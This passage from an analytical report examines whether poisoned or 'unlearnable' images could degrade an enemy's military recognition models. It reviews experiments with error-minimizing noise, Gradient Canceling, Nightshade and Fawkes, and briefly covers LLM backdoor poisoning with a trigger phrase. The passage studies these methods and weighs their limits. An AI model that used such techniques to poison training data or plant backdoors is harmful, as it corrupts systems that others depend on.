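| Linearly separable | 92.95% | 92.40% | 90.19% | 85.76% | 21.47% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 92.85% | 92.15% | 90.05% | 86.29% | 18.91% |
| One-pixel | 93.40% | 92.25% | 90.63% | 86.68% | 27.24% |
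| CUDA | 93.27% | 92.27% | 90.51% | 86.90% | 21.89% |
| Autoregressive | 92.98% | 92.66% | 90.94% | 87.93% | 10.95% |
| Error-maximizing | 92.57% | 91.16% | 90.72% | 88.11% | 12.45% |

Training on the mixture gave better results than training on the clean part alone in 31 of the 32 comparisons. The exception was error-maximizing noise at 40%, where the mixture was 0.58 points worse.

When 80% of the images are poisoned, all eight poisons leave accuracy between 85.7% and 88.1%, even though they differ widely at 100%. Their ranking also changes. Error-maximizing and autoregressive noise are among the strongest at 100% but the two weakest at 80%. Ordinary error-minimizing noise is the weakest at 100% but almost ties for the strongest at 80%. Most papers in this field compare poisons at 100%, so those results are a poor guide to which poison an army should prefer.

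When 80% of the images are altered, the mixtures score 8 to 11 points higher than the clean part alone, a much larger gap than in the 2021 paper. The mixtures score about the same in both papers, but the clean part alone gives 77.36% in this paper and 84.30% in the 2021 paper, with the same number of images. One possible reason is the length of training. If both models make the same number of passes through their images, the one trained on only the clean fifth makes a fifth as many adjustments to its parameters and may stop before it has learned all it could. The altered images may therefore add even less than the comparison suggests.

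Other groups have found much the same. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, report 91.16% accuracy from training on a clean half of CIFAR-10 alone. Adding a half altered by existing methods raised accuracy to 92.51%, but using their own poison, which was designed for mixtures, lowered it to 69.68%. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) tested pet photographs with each class either entirely clean or entirely altered. The altered classes contributed almost nothing to training, and the paper concludes that only people who alter their own pictures get any protection. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, say a fundamental property of unlearnable examples is that they "cannot substantially reduce test accuracy when only part of the dataset is perturbed".

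### Two reports of a small extra loss

Two papers from 2026 contain mixtures that did slightly worse than the clean part alone.

*When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied pretrained models, which start from parameters learned on another image collection. Such a model can already recognise shapes and textures, so it is less likely to rely on the shortcut that the poison provides. Even when every training image carried error-minimizing noise, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet reached 61.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

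The BAIT poison is meant to override what a model has already learned. It uses one pattern per class. The algorithm first trains a surrogate model for one step on images that carry the pattern of their own class. It then adjusts the patterns so that, for example, adding the truck pattern to a picture of a bird makes the surrogate classify it as a truck. When every image was altered, BAIT cut accuracy to 14.40%.

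Models trained on a mixture of clean images and images poisoned with BAIT were less accurate than models trained on the clean images alone by 0.07 points when 10% of the images were poisoned, 0.03 points at 20% and 0.53 points at 30%. From 40% upwards, the models trained on the mixture were more accurate, with a lead of 4.31 points at 90%. The results are averages over five runs, so the loss at 30% might be real, but it is very small, and the other two are negligible.

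Cai and colleagues report that FUSE fell below the clean part at three of nine shares: by 0.19 points at 40%, 0.14 at 50% and 1.06 at 70%. There are good reasons to doubt that these differences mean anything:

- Their clean-part figures at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% match those in the 2021 paper to the second decimal. They probably copied them, in which case they are comparing models trained under different conditions.
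- At a 10% share, all six poisons they tested gave higher accuracy than fully clean training, by up to 1.12 points. Since a poison is unlikely to improve a model, differences of about a point are probably noise.
- When they filtered the fine detail out of the images before training, the FUSE mixture beat the clean part at all nine shares, by 1.15 to 2.27 points.

### Why accuracy collapses so late

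Because the noise brings the loss on altered images close to zero, most of the correction a model gets from training on a mixture comes from the clean images. Suppose a model has learned only the noise. It gives the correct label of an altered image a probability of 99%, but on a clean image it gives each of the ten labels 10%. The clean image then pushes up the score of its correct label 90 times as hard as the altered image does. With 10,000 clean and 40,000 altered images, the clean ones supply about 96% of the total push. Even 500 clean images would push nearly as hard as 49,500 altered ones.

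Liu and colleagues found that unlearnable examples make a network behave more like a linear model, which would explain why a network trained only on altered images learns so little about their content. But a linear model mislabels a large share of the clean CIFAR-10 images. A network trained on a mixture would therefore still have a large loss on the clean images if it learned only a linear rule, so it keeps learning from them until it can recognise them too.

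The toy case from the previous section shows the same late collapse. Suppose the staging side shifts the surface pattern, by +5 on tanks and −5 on lorries, on only a fraction p of the training vehicles. The average pattern measurement becomes 5p for tanks and −5p for lorries. Within each class, the measurements now form two groups, one around zero and one around the shifted value, which raises the variance from 1 to 1 + 25p(1 − p). If shape keeps a weight of 1, Fisher's method then gives the pattern a weight of

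5p / (1 + 25p(1 − p))

| Poisoned share | Weight on the pattern | Accuracy on clean vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 84% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 84% |
| 50% | 0.34 | 83% |
| 80% | 0.8 | 78% |
| 95% | 2.2 | 66% |
| 100% | 5 | 58% |

When half the vehicles carry the pattern, the average shift is half as large as when all of them do, but the weight on the pattern is only a fifteenth as large. The unaltered vehicles make the pattern unreliable, so the method gives it much less weight. This reduction disappears only when nearly every vehicle carries the pattern.

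The toy case overstates how much poisoning helps the staging side. At a poisoned share of 80%, it shows a loss of six points compared with training on the clean vehicles alone, but the real experiments show no such loss. They differ because Fisher's method has to give the pattern one fixed weight, while a neural network can learn to go by the pattern where it is strong and by the shape where the pattern is weak. With unlimited data, the best rule of this kind would still label more than 83% of clean vehicles correctly at a poisoned share of 95%. In the real experiments, accuracy falls at a lower share because the network has too few clean images to learn from.

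There is some evidence that networks learn both the noise and the image content. Huang and colleagues trained models on different shares of poisoned images, then tested them on clean images to which they had added the class-wise pattern of a wrong class. With error-minimizing noise, the models followed the pattern in about three-quarters of cases only when the poisoned share was at least 80%. A model trained at that share also correctly labelled 87% of images without a pattern, so it could still use the content when the noise was absent.

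### Comparison with hiding the equipment

Training a model on only the clean images simulates a force that keeps its equipment out of the enemy's pictures. In nearly all of these comparisons, hiding the equipment would have damaged the enemy's model more than poisoning the images. In most of the exceptions, the difference was about a point or less. The only large exception came from the poison that Zhang and colleagues designed for mixtures of clean and poisoned images.

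Hiding a vehicle also has a much more immediate benefit, because an enemy who can't see it can't easily attack it. An unlearnable vehicle stays visible, and a model may even recognise it more easily, since a network trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned images can learn the pattern as an extra sign of the class. The staging side would have to remove the pattern before it could benefit from any confusion, as in the example of the red stars.

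Poisoning might still be useful where hiding is impractical. A vehicle that has to drive along an open road will appear in drone footage whatever its crew does, and a painted pattern doesn't stop it from moving. The enemy would also waste some effort labelling images that barely improve its model. Hiding sometimes even helps the enemy when it fails, because pictures of half-covered tanks can be used to train a model to spot them. But these advantages are fairly small, and they depend on finding a physical pattern that works as well as digital noise.

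### What a share of 1% or 5% could achieve

In the 2021 experiment, training without a fifth of the images lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. Extending the same curve suggests that withholding 5% would lower it by about a quarter of a point, and withholding 1% by about 0.05 points, or five images in a test set of 10,000. Poisoning the same images would probably lower accuracy less than withholding them. With a test set of that size, chance typically moves a score near 95% by about 0.2 points, so the collecting side would be unlikely to notice either drop.

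Even this overstates what the staging side could achieve, because the experimenters turned clean images into poisoned ones, so the clean part shrank as the poisoned share grew. An army's altered images would instead be added to an archive the enemy already has. In the earlier example, a 5% share takes about 260,000 altered frames, but the enemy still has its 5 million clean ones. The enemy's model should therefore remain about as good as it was. The staging side can only stop it from improving as much as it would have with clean new frames.

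That improvement would be small. In the 2021 table, errors were at best roughly inversely proportional to the number of images. A quarter more images meant 19% fewer errors. Returns usually diminish as a collection grows, so that rate probably overstates the gain for millions of frames. Even at that rate, a detector that misses 30% of its targets would miss 29.7% if clean new frames made up 1% of its training set, and 28.5% if they made up 5%. A perfect poison would deny the enemy that gain of 0.3 or 1.5 percentage points.

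The enemy can also make up the loss by collecting more images. If 5% of the images it gathers are worthless, it needs about 5% more to have the same number of good ones. If 80% are worthless, it needs five times as many, which could be a serious burden. But the staging side would need 20 million altered frames to reach that share if the enemy had 5 million clean ones.

### What the benchmarks leave out

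All the accuracy figures above come from CIFAR-10, which differs from a military collection in several ways.

Its pictures are only 32 pixels square. A larger picture has more pixel values for a pattern to change, so the shortcut might be easier to learn. But clean images of any size in a mixture would still have a high loss until the network learned their content, so the basic result would probably hold.

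Most of the experiments trained networks from scratch. Li and colleagues point out that people often start from pretrained models because training from scratch needs so many labelled images. An army collecting images would have the same reason to use a pretrained model, and would benefit because such a model needs fewer clean images to learn a new task. Huang and colleagues found a similar advantage for the collecting side when they altered the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a dataset. The network learned to compare faces from the other people's photographs and could still verify the identities of the 50 fairly well, though less well than those of the others.

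The random choice of images matters more. When an experimenter alters a random 20% of CIFAR-10, the remaining 80% shows the same kinds of birds and trucks from similar angles. The images that a force can alter all show its own equipment, in the places and seasons where it is fighting. If it fields a new vehicle, the enemy's old images may contain nothing similar, and losing the new ones would hurt the enemy far more than the benchmarks suggest. Hiding the vehicle would deny the enemy the same images, though, so this doesn't give poisoning an advantage over hiding.

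The classes in CIFAR-10 are all the same size, but if 1% of the images in a battlefield collection were poisoned, they could include every picture of a rare radar vehicle. The enemy's model might then fail to recognise that vehicle at all, though its overall accuracy would hardly change.

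## Poisons designed to do more harm than missing data

Images with error-minimizing noise soon stop changing a model's parameters during training, so they do little harm when mixed with clean images. To damage what the model learns from a clean majority, a minority of poisoned images would have to keep changing the parameters, in ways that counteract the changes the clean images produce.

A few groups have designed poisons to do more harm than missing data would. Most of them add poisoned images to an intact clean collection, which is also how an army's altered pictures would reach an enemy archive. They report the number of poisoned images relative to the number of clean ones, so 3 added to every 100 clean images make up 2.9% of the total (3/103), and 100 added to every 100 make up 50%. The trainer keeps every clean image, so any drop in accuracy is harm that hiding the equipment could not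 have caused.

### The attacker moves first

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, treat poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader acts and a follower responds. The attacker leads by choosing the poisoned images. The trainer follows by training on the clean and poisoned images together. The attacker's problem is:

choose the poisoned images P to maximise L(V, θ*), where θ* minimises L(T ∪ P, θ)

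Here T is the clean training set, V is a set of clean validation images that the attacker keeps out of training, θ stands for the model's parameters, and L is the loss. The min-min method lowers the loss on the poisoned images, whereas the attacker in this game cares only about the loss on clean images the model has not seen.

The problem is hard because a poisoned image affects the validation loss only through the parameters that training arrives at. To find out whether a pixel should be lighter or darker, the attacker needs three things: the direction in which a change of parameters would raise the validation loss, how far a given push would move the fully trained parameters in that direction, and how changing the pixel would change the push. With f for the training loss, ℓ for the validation loss and x for the poisoned images, the resulting gradient is

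−(∇²ₓθ f) (∇²θθ f)⁻¹ (∇θ ℓ)

The middle factor is the inverse of a matrix with one row for every parameter. For a modern network, that matrix is far too large to store, so the algorithm approximates the inverse's effect by iteratively solving a system of linear equations. The algorithm makes one attacker update, trains the model for 20 steps, and repeats.

The attacker trains a second network that takes real training images with their labels and outputs altered copies, rather than adjusting the poisoned images one by one. Lu and colleagues first train this network to reproduce its input, so that the copies still look like the originals, and they leave the labels unchanged, which makes the attack clean-label.

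Adding 3 such images for every 100 clean ones cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 94.95% to 89.41%. This loss of 5.54 points more than doubled the number of errors. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, a small convolutional network lost 1.11 points, from 99.13% to 98.02%. In the same CIFAR-10 set-up, an equal number of images with error-minimizing noise lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.19 points, and wrong labels lowered it by 0.16. The 94.95% baseline may come from the 2021 experiments, which include the same figure, but Lu and colleagues' own training reached nearly that accuracy under the two weak attacks.

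So a small minority of images can do real damage, but this attacker has the enemy's training images and knows the type of model and the training procedure. It can also set every pixel of its own images. Computing the poison for the ResNet-18 took 162 hours on eight graphics cards.

Knowing the exact model may be the least important of these advantages. On MNIST, poison computed against the convolutional network lowered a fully connected network's accuracy by 1.47 points, almost the same as poison computed for that network. Poison computed against a simpler model, the linear classifier logistic regression, transferred less well and lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points. A staging side with a good surrogate model might therefore not need to know the enemy's model.

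The size of the enemy's collection could be a bigger obstacle. The Avengers Labs archive is a hundred times the size of CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues tested two older attacks on subsets of MNIST, always adding 3 poisoned images per 100 clean ones, and found that both grew weaker as the training set grew. One of them had done well earlier against networks trained on 1,000 images, but on the full dataset it lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 points.

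### Cancelling the push of the clean images

A year later, in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) reversed the approach. The attacker first chooses a bad model, called the target, and then computes images that would make training stop at that model.

The target is a trained network whose parameters have been edited directly to raise its loss. This editing involves no poisoning and requires access to the model. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the edited network is 21.69 points less accurate than the original.

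Training stops where the pushes of all the images balance. At a bad target they normally don't, because the clean images push the parameters back towards a better model. The poisoned images have to cancel this push:

g_clean(θ) + ε · g_poison(θ) = 0

Here g is the average gradient of the loss over each group of images, and ε is the number of poisoned images per clean one. The attack, called Gradient Canceling, starts with randomly chosen training images, keeps their labels, and adjusts their pixels to bring the left-hand side as close to zero as possible.

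Whether it can reach zero depends on ε. The clearest case is logistic regression with two classes. Give each image x a label y of +1 or −1, and define its margin as

t = y (θ · x)

The margin is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. The loss is log(1 + e^(−t)), and its gradient with respect to θ is −yx / (1 + e^t). Taking the inner product with θ gives a single number for each image:

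θ · g = −t / (1 + e^t)

The sign shows whether the image pushes the parameters to shrink or to grow. A wrongly classified image has a negative margin, so the number is positive, and training can lower the loss by shrinking the parameters, which makes the classifier less confident. A correctly classified image gives a negative number because larger parameters would raise its margin further.

A bad target gets many clean images wrong, so their average is usually positive. The poisoned images must then supply an equal negative amount, and there is a limit to how much each one can supply. At a margin of zero it supplies nothing. At a very large margin it again supplies almost nothing, because the classifier already fits it. The quantity t / (1 + e^t) peaks at a margin of about 1.28, where it equals 0.278. The poisoned images can therefore balance the clean ones only if

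ε ≥ τ = (average of θ · g over the clean images) / 0.278

If the average over the clean images is 0.05, the threshold τ is 0.05/0.278, or about 0.18. The attacker needs at least 18 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones, which is 15% of the mixture. With fewer, training would not stop at this target, however extreme the pixels in the poisoned images.

### What the threshold rules out

The threshold applies to one exact set of parameters. Other parameters may do the same damage with less poison, so the threshold is not necessarily the minimum needed to damage a model.

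Suppose a target classifier gets 32% of the clean images wrong, with every margin at either +1 or −1. The average is then about 0.05, as in the example above. Doubling or halving all the parameters doubles or halves the margins without changing any of the classifier's answers, so its accuracy stays the same. After doubling, the attacker needs about 144 poisoned images per 100 clean ones. Halving the original parameters instead makes the average negative, and the threshold drops to zero.

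Lu and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST. Halving the parameters of the target for logistic regression lowered its threshold from 1.15 to 0.54. The damage from 3 poisoned images per 100 rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points.

Even when the threshold is zero, using fewer poisoned images means each one must have a larger effect on the model. In the mathematical analysis, pixel values can grow roughly in proportion to 1/ε to produce that effect, but pixels in a photograph can't be brighter than white.

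The constant in the formula is larger for problems with more classes. For ten classes it is about 1.10, so the provable threshold is roughly a quarter of the two-class one. For neural networks, reaching the threshold is necessary but doesn't guarantee success. Lu and colleagues still quote thresholds calculated with the two-class constant because those matched their experiments better.

### Measured losses at each share

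The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost, as reported in the 2023 paper. TinyImageNet has 100,000 small training photographs in 200 classes, and ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Attack | 2.9% poisoned | 9.1% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | Game | 2.79 | 4.01 | 8.97 |
| | | Gradient Canceling | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
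| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | Game | 1.11 | 1.31 | 4.76 |
| | | Gradient Canceling | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | Game | 5.54 | 6.28 | 17.21 |
| | | Gradient Canceling | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | Game | 4.42 | 6.52 | 14.33 |
| | | Gradient Canceling | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

Gradient Canceling does more damage than the game in every comparison. Reaching the target for ResNet-18 would take at least 129 poisoned images per 100 clean ones and would lower accuracy by 21.69 points. With only 3 per 100, the attack lowers accuracy by 13.73 points, and increasing that to 100 per 100 adds less than five points.

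Among the experiments described here, these are by far the largest losses for a ResNet-18 with so few poisoned images and unchanged labels. There are two reasons to discount them. First, the basic attack lets pixel values leave the range found in clean images. When Lu and colleagues forced them back into that range on MNIST, the convolutional network's loss at 3 poisoned images per 100 fell from 9.55 points to 5.87, and a fully connected network's fell from 6.10 to 3.25. These lower losses are still several times those caused by the game, and they are the ones that matter for anything a camera could record. Second, Lu and colleagues started training from the same random parameters for every attack, so the table doesn't show how much the damage varies between training runs.

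For a staging side, the worst problem is the term g_clean, the combined push of the enemy's whole archive on the model, which the poison has to cancel. An army could estimate g_clean from its own photographs of the same kinds of vehicles, but if the estimate is wrong in some directions, part of the push remains and the clean images would move the model back along those directions. The paper acknowledges that access to the clean training data and a fixed type of model may not be realistic.

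The labels are less of a problem, because the attack keeps them. But an enemy analyst may not label an image "tank" if it no longer looks like one, or may throw it away, whereas the experimenters could attach the original label to whatever the algorithm produced.

### Claims for even smaller shares

Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, report that as little as 1% of poisoned data can reduce a neural network to guessing. They start with an attacker who can tamper with the gradients during training, then reconstruct data points that produce the same malicious gradients, using a technique other researchers developed to recover private images from gradients. They describe this as a worst-case scenario. It shows that even a small share of poisoned data can do harm in principle, which qualifies the results on unlearnable examples, but a painted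 vehicle is very different from a data point built to reproduce a chosen gradient.

*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method with an even smaller share of poisoned images. Many networks have units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input stays negative for every training image, the unit receives no correction through its output and can stop learning permanently. The attackers put their own model into a state where many units are close to this condition, then compute synthetic images that imitate the gradients of that state. They give all the images the same digit label and add them to the victim's training set.

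With 200 such images added to the 60,000 in MNIST (0.33%), most of the trained networks reached 86–88% accuracy after five passes through the data, compared with about 96% for clean training. The effect is large for so few images, but unstable. Some of the networks recovered within the five passes, and each result comes from a single run. Adding 2,000 images, 200 for each of the ten digits, returned accuracy to about the clean level. A loss of 8 to 10 points is also roughly what would result if a network stopped recognising one digit altogether, so the damage may be limited to one digit rather than general.

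This attacker has none of the staging side's limits. The attacker knows the model, the loss function and the training data, creates the images from scratch and assigns their labels. The network is also small and fully connected, a design that image recognisers rarely use now.

### Making the classes overlap

The poison by Zhang and colleagues lowered accuracy from 91.16% to 69.68% when they added it to a clean half of CIFAR-10. It makes the classes harder to tell apart in training, whereas error-minimizing noise makes them easier to tell apart.

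The method is based on the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier for a given kind of data. If 60% of the vehicles with a certain appearance are tanks and 40% are lorries, the best answer is "tank", and it is wrong 40% of the time. The Bayes error averages this unavoidable error over all appearances:

average over x of [ 1 − max over classes c of p(c | x) ]

No two photographs are identical, so one can't estimate p(c | x) by counting. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from similar images instead. A ResNet-18 converts every image into a list of features. The algorithm then measures how similar each image's features are to those of every other image and adds up the similarities for each class. If birds account for 70% of the total similarity, the estimated probability of "bird" is 70%.

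The algorithm then changes the pixels, by at most 8/255 each, to lower the largest probability for each image. This moves images of different classes closer together in the feature space. When the experimenters altered all of CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 5.65% to 24.53%. When a dataset mixes clean and altered images, they leave the clean ones unchanged but still include them in the similarity calculation.

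This could explain why the poison remains effective in a mixture when others don't. A network cannot easily fit images whose features in the network resemble those of several classes, so their loss stays high and they keep changing the parameters, whereas images with error-minimizing noise soon stop doing so. This is only an interpretation, and the evidence for the method has several gaps.

The paper's title includes the phrase "provably unlearnable", but its theorem shows only that, if the steps are small enough, altering the images will not lower their estimated Bayes error. A corollary extends this to a collection in which some images stay clean. Neither result establishes how much the estimate will rise, and it may not rise at all. The proof also needs an objective whose slope changes smoothly, but taking the maximum over classes makes the slope change abruptly at some points.

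The estimate also differs from the true Bayes error. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two converge as the number of images n grows, with an error term proportional to 1/√(nσ^d), where d is the number of features and σ sets how close two images must be to count as similar. With σ at 0.5 and 50,000 images, this factor is already about 4.6 for 20 features, too large to usefully bound a rate that cannot exceed 1, and a standard ResNet-18 has 512 features. The convergence result also assumes independent samples, which an algorithm that adjusts all the altered images together doesn't produce.

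The most important gap is that raising the Bayes error of the training data is neither enough to lower accuracy on clean images nor necessary for it. If a training set contains every photograph ten times, six times with the right label and four times with a wrong one, its Bayes error is 40%, but the best classifier for it gives every photograph the right label and so would make no mistakes on a clean test. Conversely, error-minimizing noise makes the training images almost perfectly separable, so their Bayes error is close to zero, but a network trained on them still fails on clean images.

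The case for the method therefore rests on its experiments, and the loss of 21.5 points at a 50% share is striking. A ResNet-18 lost 18.33 points to Gradient Canceling at the same share, but that attack had no 8/255 limit on its pixel changes. However, Zhang and colleagues compared their poison with only two others, the original error-minimizing noise and a 2023 method that pushes images away from the centre of their class. They included neither of Lu and colleagues' attacks, although those were designed for mixtures.

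The poison's advantage over error-minimizing noise also seems to depend on the share of images poisoned. The paper reports that it lowers accuracy by 8 points more on average, but the difference is almost 23 points at a 50% share, so it must be much smaller at some other shares. When every image is poisoned, the method lowers accuracy to 28.12%, a weaker result than the 20.50% the paper quotes for an existing method.

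No independent replication appears to have been published, although the code is public. One would be valuable because other evidence weighs against the result. Neural networks usually learn well despite contradictory training data. In Lu and colleagues' tests on MNIST, adding as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones lowered two networks' accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. It would be surprising if changes too faint to see did so much more harm than plainly wrong labels, although carefully chosen changes can have effects that random errors cannot.

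Even if the result holds, a force in the field could not use the method as it stands. The method requires a separate pixel pattern for each photograph, a feature extractor similar to the enemy's, and the clean images that the altered ones must overlap with, though it doesn't require control of the labels. The only part with an obvious physical counterpart is the general idea of making one class resemble another.

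### Why backdoors need so few samples

In one recent study, the share of training data that was poisoned hardly affected whether the attack worked. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

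The paper calls this a denial-of-service attack, but it is a backdoor rather than availability poisoning, because the models still produced normal text when the trigger was absent.

Clean text doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of it barely weakens a backdoor, whereas general damage has to overcome every clean image in the collection. In the logistic regression example, the attacker needed 18 poisoned images per 100 clean ones. At that rate, an attacker would need 900,000 poisoned images against an archive of 5 million frames and 9 million against one of 50 million, while a backdoor might need about the same few hundred for both.

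The damage also shrinks quickly as the poisoned share falls, for a reason that a model with one parameter can illustrate. Let θ be the distance from the best value for clean data, and let the clean loss near that value be ½hθ². A poisoned share ε adds a steady push of strength g. For small shares, the two forces balance at a distance of about εg/h, and the clean loss there is higher by

ε²g² / 2h

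The damage grows with the square of the poisoned share of the data, so 1% poison does a hundredth of the damage that 10% does. This is because a smooth loss curve is flat at its minimum, so a small shift away from the minimum raises the loss very little. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that this rule holds generally when the losses are smooth and the clean optimum is well defined.

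Real models don't follow this simple rule exactly. Halder and colleagues trained language models on text with a controlled share of random poison, and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage grew as a power of the share, but the exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. They reproduced similar behaviour in a simplified regression problem where rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. In one version of that problem, the exponent is 0.6 when the number of samples grows in step with the number of dimensions, and 1.33 when samples are plentiful. Cutting the share from 10% to 1% would then reduce the damage to about a quarter in the first case and a twentieth in the second, instead of the hundredth predicted by the simple rule. Small shares can therefore matter more than that rule suggests,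 particularly when clean data are scarce.

In that regression problem, however, the attacker sets the target values of the poisoned examples, which are the equivalent of labels, and makes them more extreme as the poisoned share gets smaller. An army can't do this. Gradient Canceling likewise computes a new set of images for each share, which probably explains why 3 images per 100 did most of the damage of 100 per 100. The square rule applies to a poison that stays the same whatever its share. A painted vehicle is closer to that case, because its paint stays the same when the enemy photographs it less often.

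## Denying one class instead of the whole model

A force supplies only a small part of the enemy's images, but it may supply nearly all the images of its own newest equipment. Suppose the enemy has 200,000 labelled images, 2,000 of them show a new type of missile launcher, and the launcher carries a pattern in 1,900 of those. Only 0.95% of all the images are poisoned, far too few to damage the whole model, but 95% of the launcher images are poisoned.

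If the model then failed on every launcher without the pattern, its overall accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point. The enemy could easily miss that drop unless it tested each class separately on images without the pattern.

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, made a similar argument about text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. They counted how often each noun appeared in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a training collection of 600 million captioned pictures. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions. So an attacker who wants to corrupt one concept has to outweigh only the data on that concept and closely related ones.

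One test in the Nightshade paper used an image generator trained on a million captioned pictures, of which 2,260 on average related to the concept under attack. Adding 500 wrongly captioned pictures (0.05% of the training set), such as cats captioned as dogs, made the model draw the wrong thing 82% of the time, according to human judges. The Nightshade method itself alters the pictures, for example changing pictures of dogs so that their features resemble those of cats. It needed poisoned pictures equal to only about 2% of the clean data related to the concept, and the number needed rose in proportion to that data.

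The argument about sparse data applies to an army's case, but the 2% figure does not. In these tests, the attacker chooses the captions and alters each picture digitally, and every altered picture trains the model on the same wrong association. A pattern that only gives the model an alternative to the vehicle's real features has to appear on a far larger share of the class.

### Experiments that alter a whole class

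Huang and colleagues added error-minimizing noise to all 5,000 training images of birds in CIFAR-10 and left the other nine classes clean. With class-wise noise, the resulting ResNet-18 misclassified almost all clean test images of birds. Sample-wise noise also worked, but less well. The model still learned the other classes about as well as before, and it did not mistake their images for birds.

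The method also worked on several classes at once. The experimenters used patterns computed on ImageNet to alter the images of aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks. The model failed on those four classes but still recognised the six kinds of animal.

A third experiment is less encouraging for a force with a new vehicle. Huang and colleagues computed sample-wise noise for the ships in CIFAR-10, then added the altered ships to CIFAR-100 as an extra class. The model recognised 60% of clean ships early in training but later stopped recognising them. They suspect that ships share features with other classes in CIFAR-100. A new launcher likewise shares wheels, cab and hull with vehicles the enemy already knows.

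In 2026, Cai and colleagues repeated the bird experiment with FUSE and also altered several classes at once. Accuracy on the altered classes dropped to nearly 0%, and the errors again went in one direction.

Withholding the 5,000 pictures would also have produced a score near zero, because a model that had never seen a bird would score zero on birds. But an enemy with no pictures of the launcher knows about the gap, whereas one with 2,000 correctly labelled pictures, and a model that does well on held-out images from the same collection, has reason to think that it can recognise the launcher.

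### Fifty faces among ten thousand

Huang and colleagues' face experiment comes closer to the proportions of the launcher example. They altered the training photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in the WebFace collection, about 0.5%, and computed the noise with the help of photographs of 100 people from a different collection. A network trained on the altered collection recognised the 50 people in 16% of their clean test photographs and everyone else in 86%. That is a large loss but not complete denial, because guessing among that many people would succeed only about once in ten thousand attempts. Fowl and colleagues lowered the figure to 8% with error-maximizing noise, for which they used a model already trained on WebFace.

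*Fawkes* (2020) describes an earlier tool, by some of the researchers behind Nightshade, that alters a person's photographs so that their features resemble those of somebody else. The researchers uploaded 50 altered photographs of one team member to commercial face-recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, then tested the services on 32 unaltered ones. When the researchers computed the alterations on a model hardened against adversarial examples, none of the services identified the person in any of the 32. Alterations computed on an ordinary model gave full protection against Microsoft's service, 34% against Amazon's and none against Face++. A staging side might therefore be able to deny a class to a model it has never seen, but its success could depend on which surrogate model it uses to compute the alterations.

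Despite the denial, the network could still verify the faces of the 50 people fairly well, because it had learned to compare faces from everyone else's photographs. The network turns each photograph into a list of features, and the system accepts a pair if the two lists are similar enough. Earlier research had found that 2,622 people, about a quarter of WebFace, are enough to train a good feature extractor.

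An enemy could do the same with vehicles. If it has trained a feature extractor on thousands of other vehicles, it can store the features of one clean photograph of the launcher and compare every new sighting with them, so the 1,900 patterned images would hardly matter.

### When some of the class stays clean

All the results above except Nightshade's come from altering every training image of the class. The toy case of tanks and lorries can show how much a few clean images change. As before, shape averages +1 for tanks and −1 for lorries, with a standard deviation of 1, and the collection has equal numbers of both. The staging side now puts an unmistakable pattern on a share s of the tanks and on none of the lorries. Among the vehicles without a pattern, there are then only 1 − s tanks for every lorry. The best possible classifier allows for this, and answers "tank" for an unpatterned vehicle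 only when

shape > ½ ln(1 / (1 − s))

At a class share of 95%, the threshold is 1.5, so the average tank falls below it. If the two types are easier to tell apart, with averages of +2 and −2, the threshold is half as high.

| Class share | Clean tanks recognised, averages ±1 | Clean tanks recognised, averages ±2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 98% |
| 50% | 74% | 97% |
| 80% | 58% | 94% |
| 95% | 31% | 89% |
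| 99% | 10% | 80% |

The higher threshold also makes the classifier less likely to mistake a lorry for a tank, which matches the one-directional errors in the bird experiment. The scheme works much better on a vehicle that looks like others than on one with a distinctive shape.

Hiding the same tanks would give the same figures, since the classifier would again have trained on 1 − s clean tanks for every lorry. In this simple case, the enemy can undo the loss by lowering the threshold. A real network is harder to repair, because it has to learn what a clean tank looks like from only a few clean images.

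*Fawkes* tests class share directly. When more than 15% of a person's training photographs were unaltered, the model failed to identify the person in fewer than 39% of clean photographs, so protection had mostly gone by a class share of 85%. It fails because the model can learn that the altered and clean photographs show the same person. The same probably applies to error-minimizing noise, although the alterations in *Fawkes* work differently, by shifting features towards another person.

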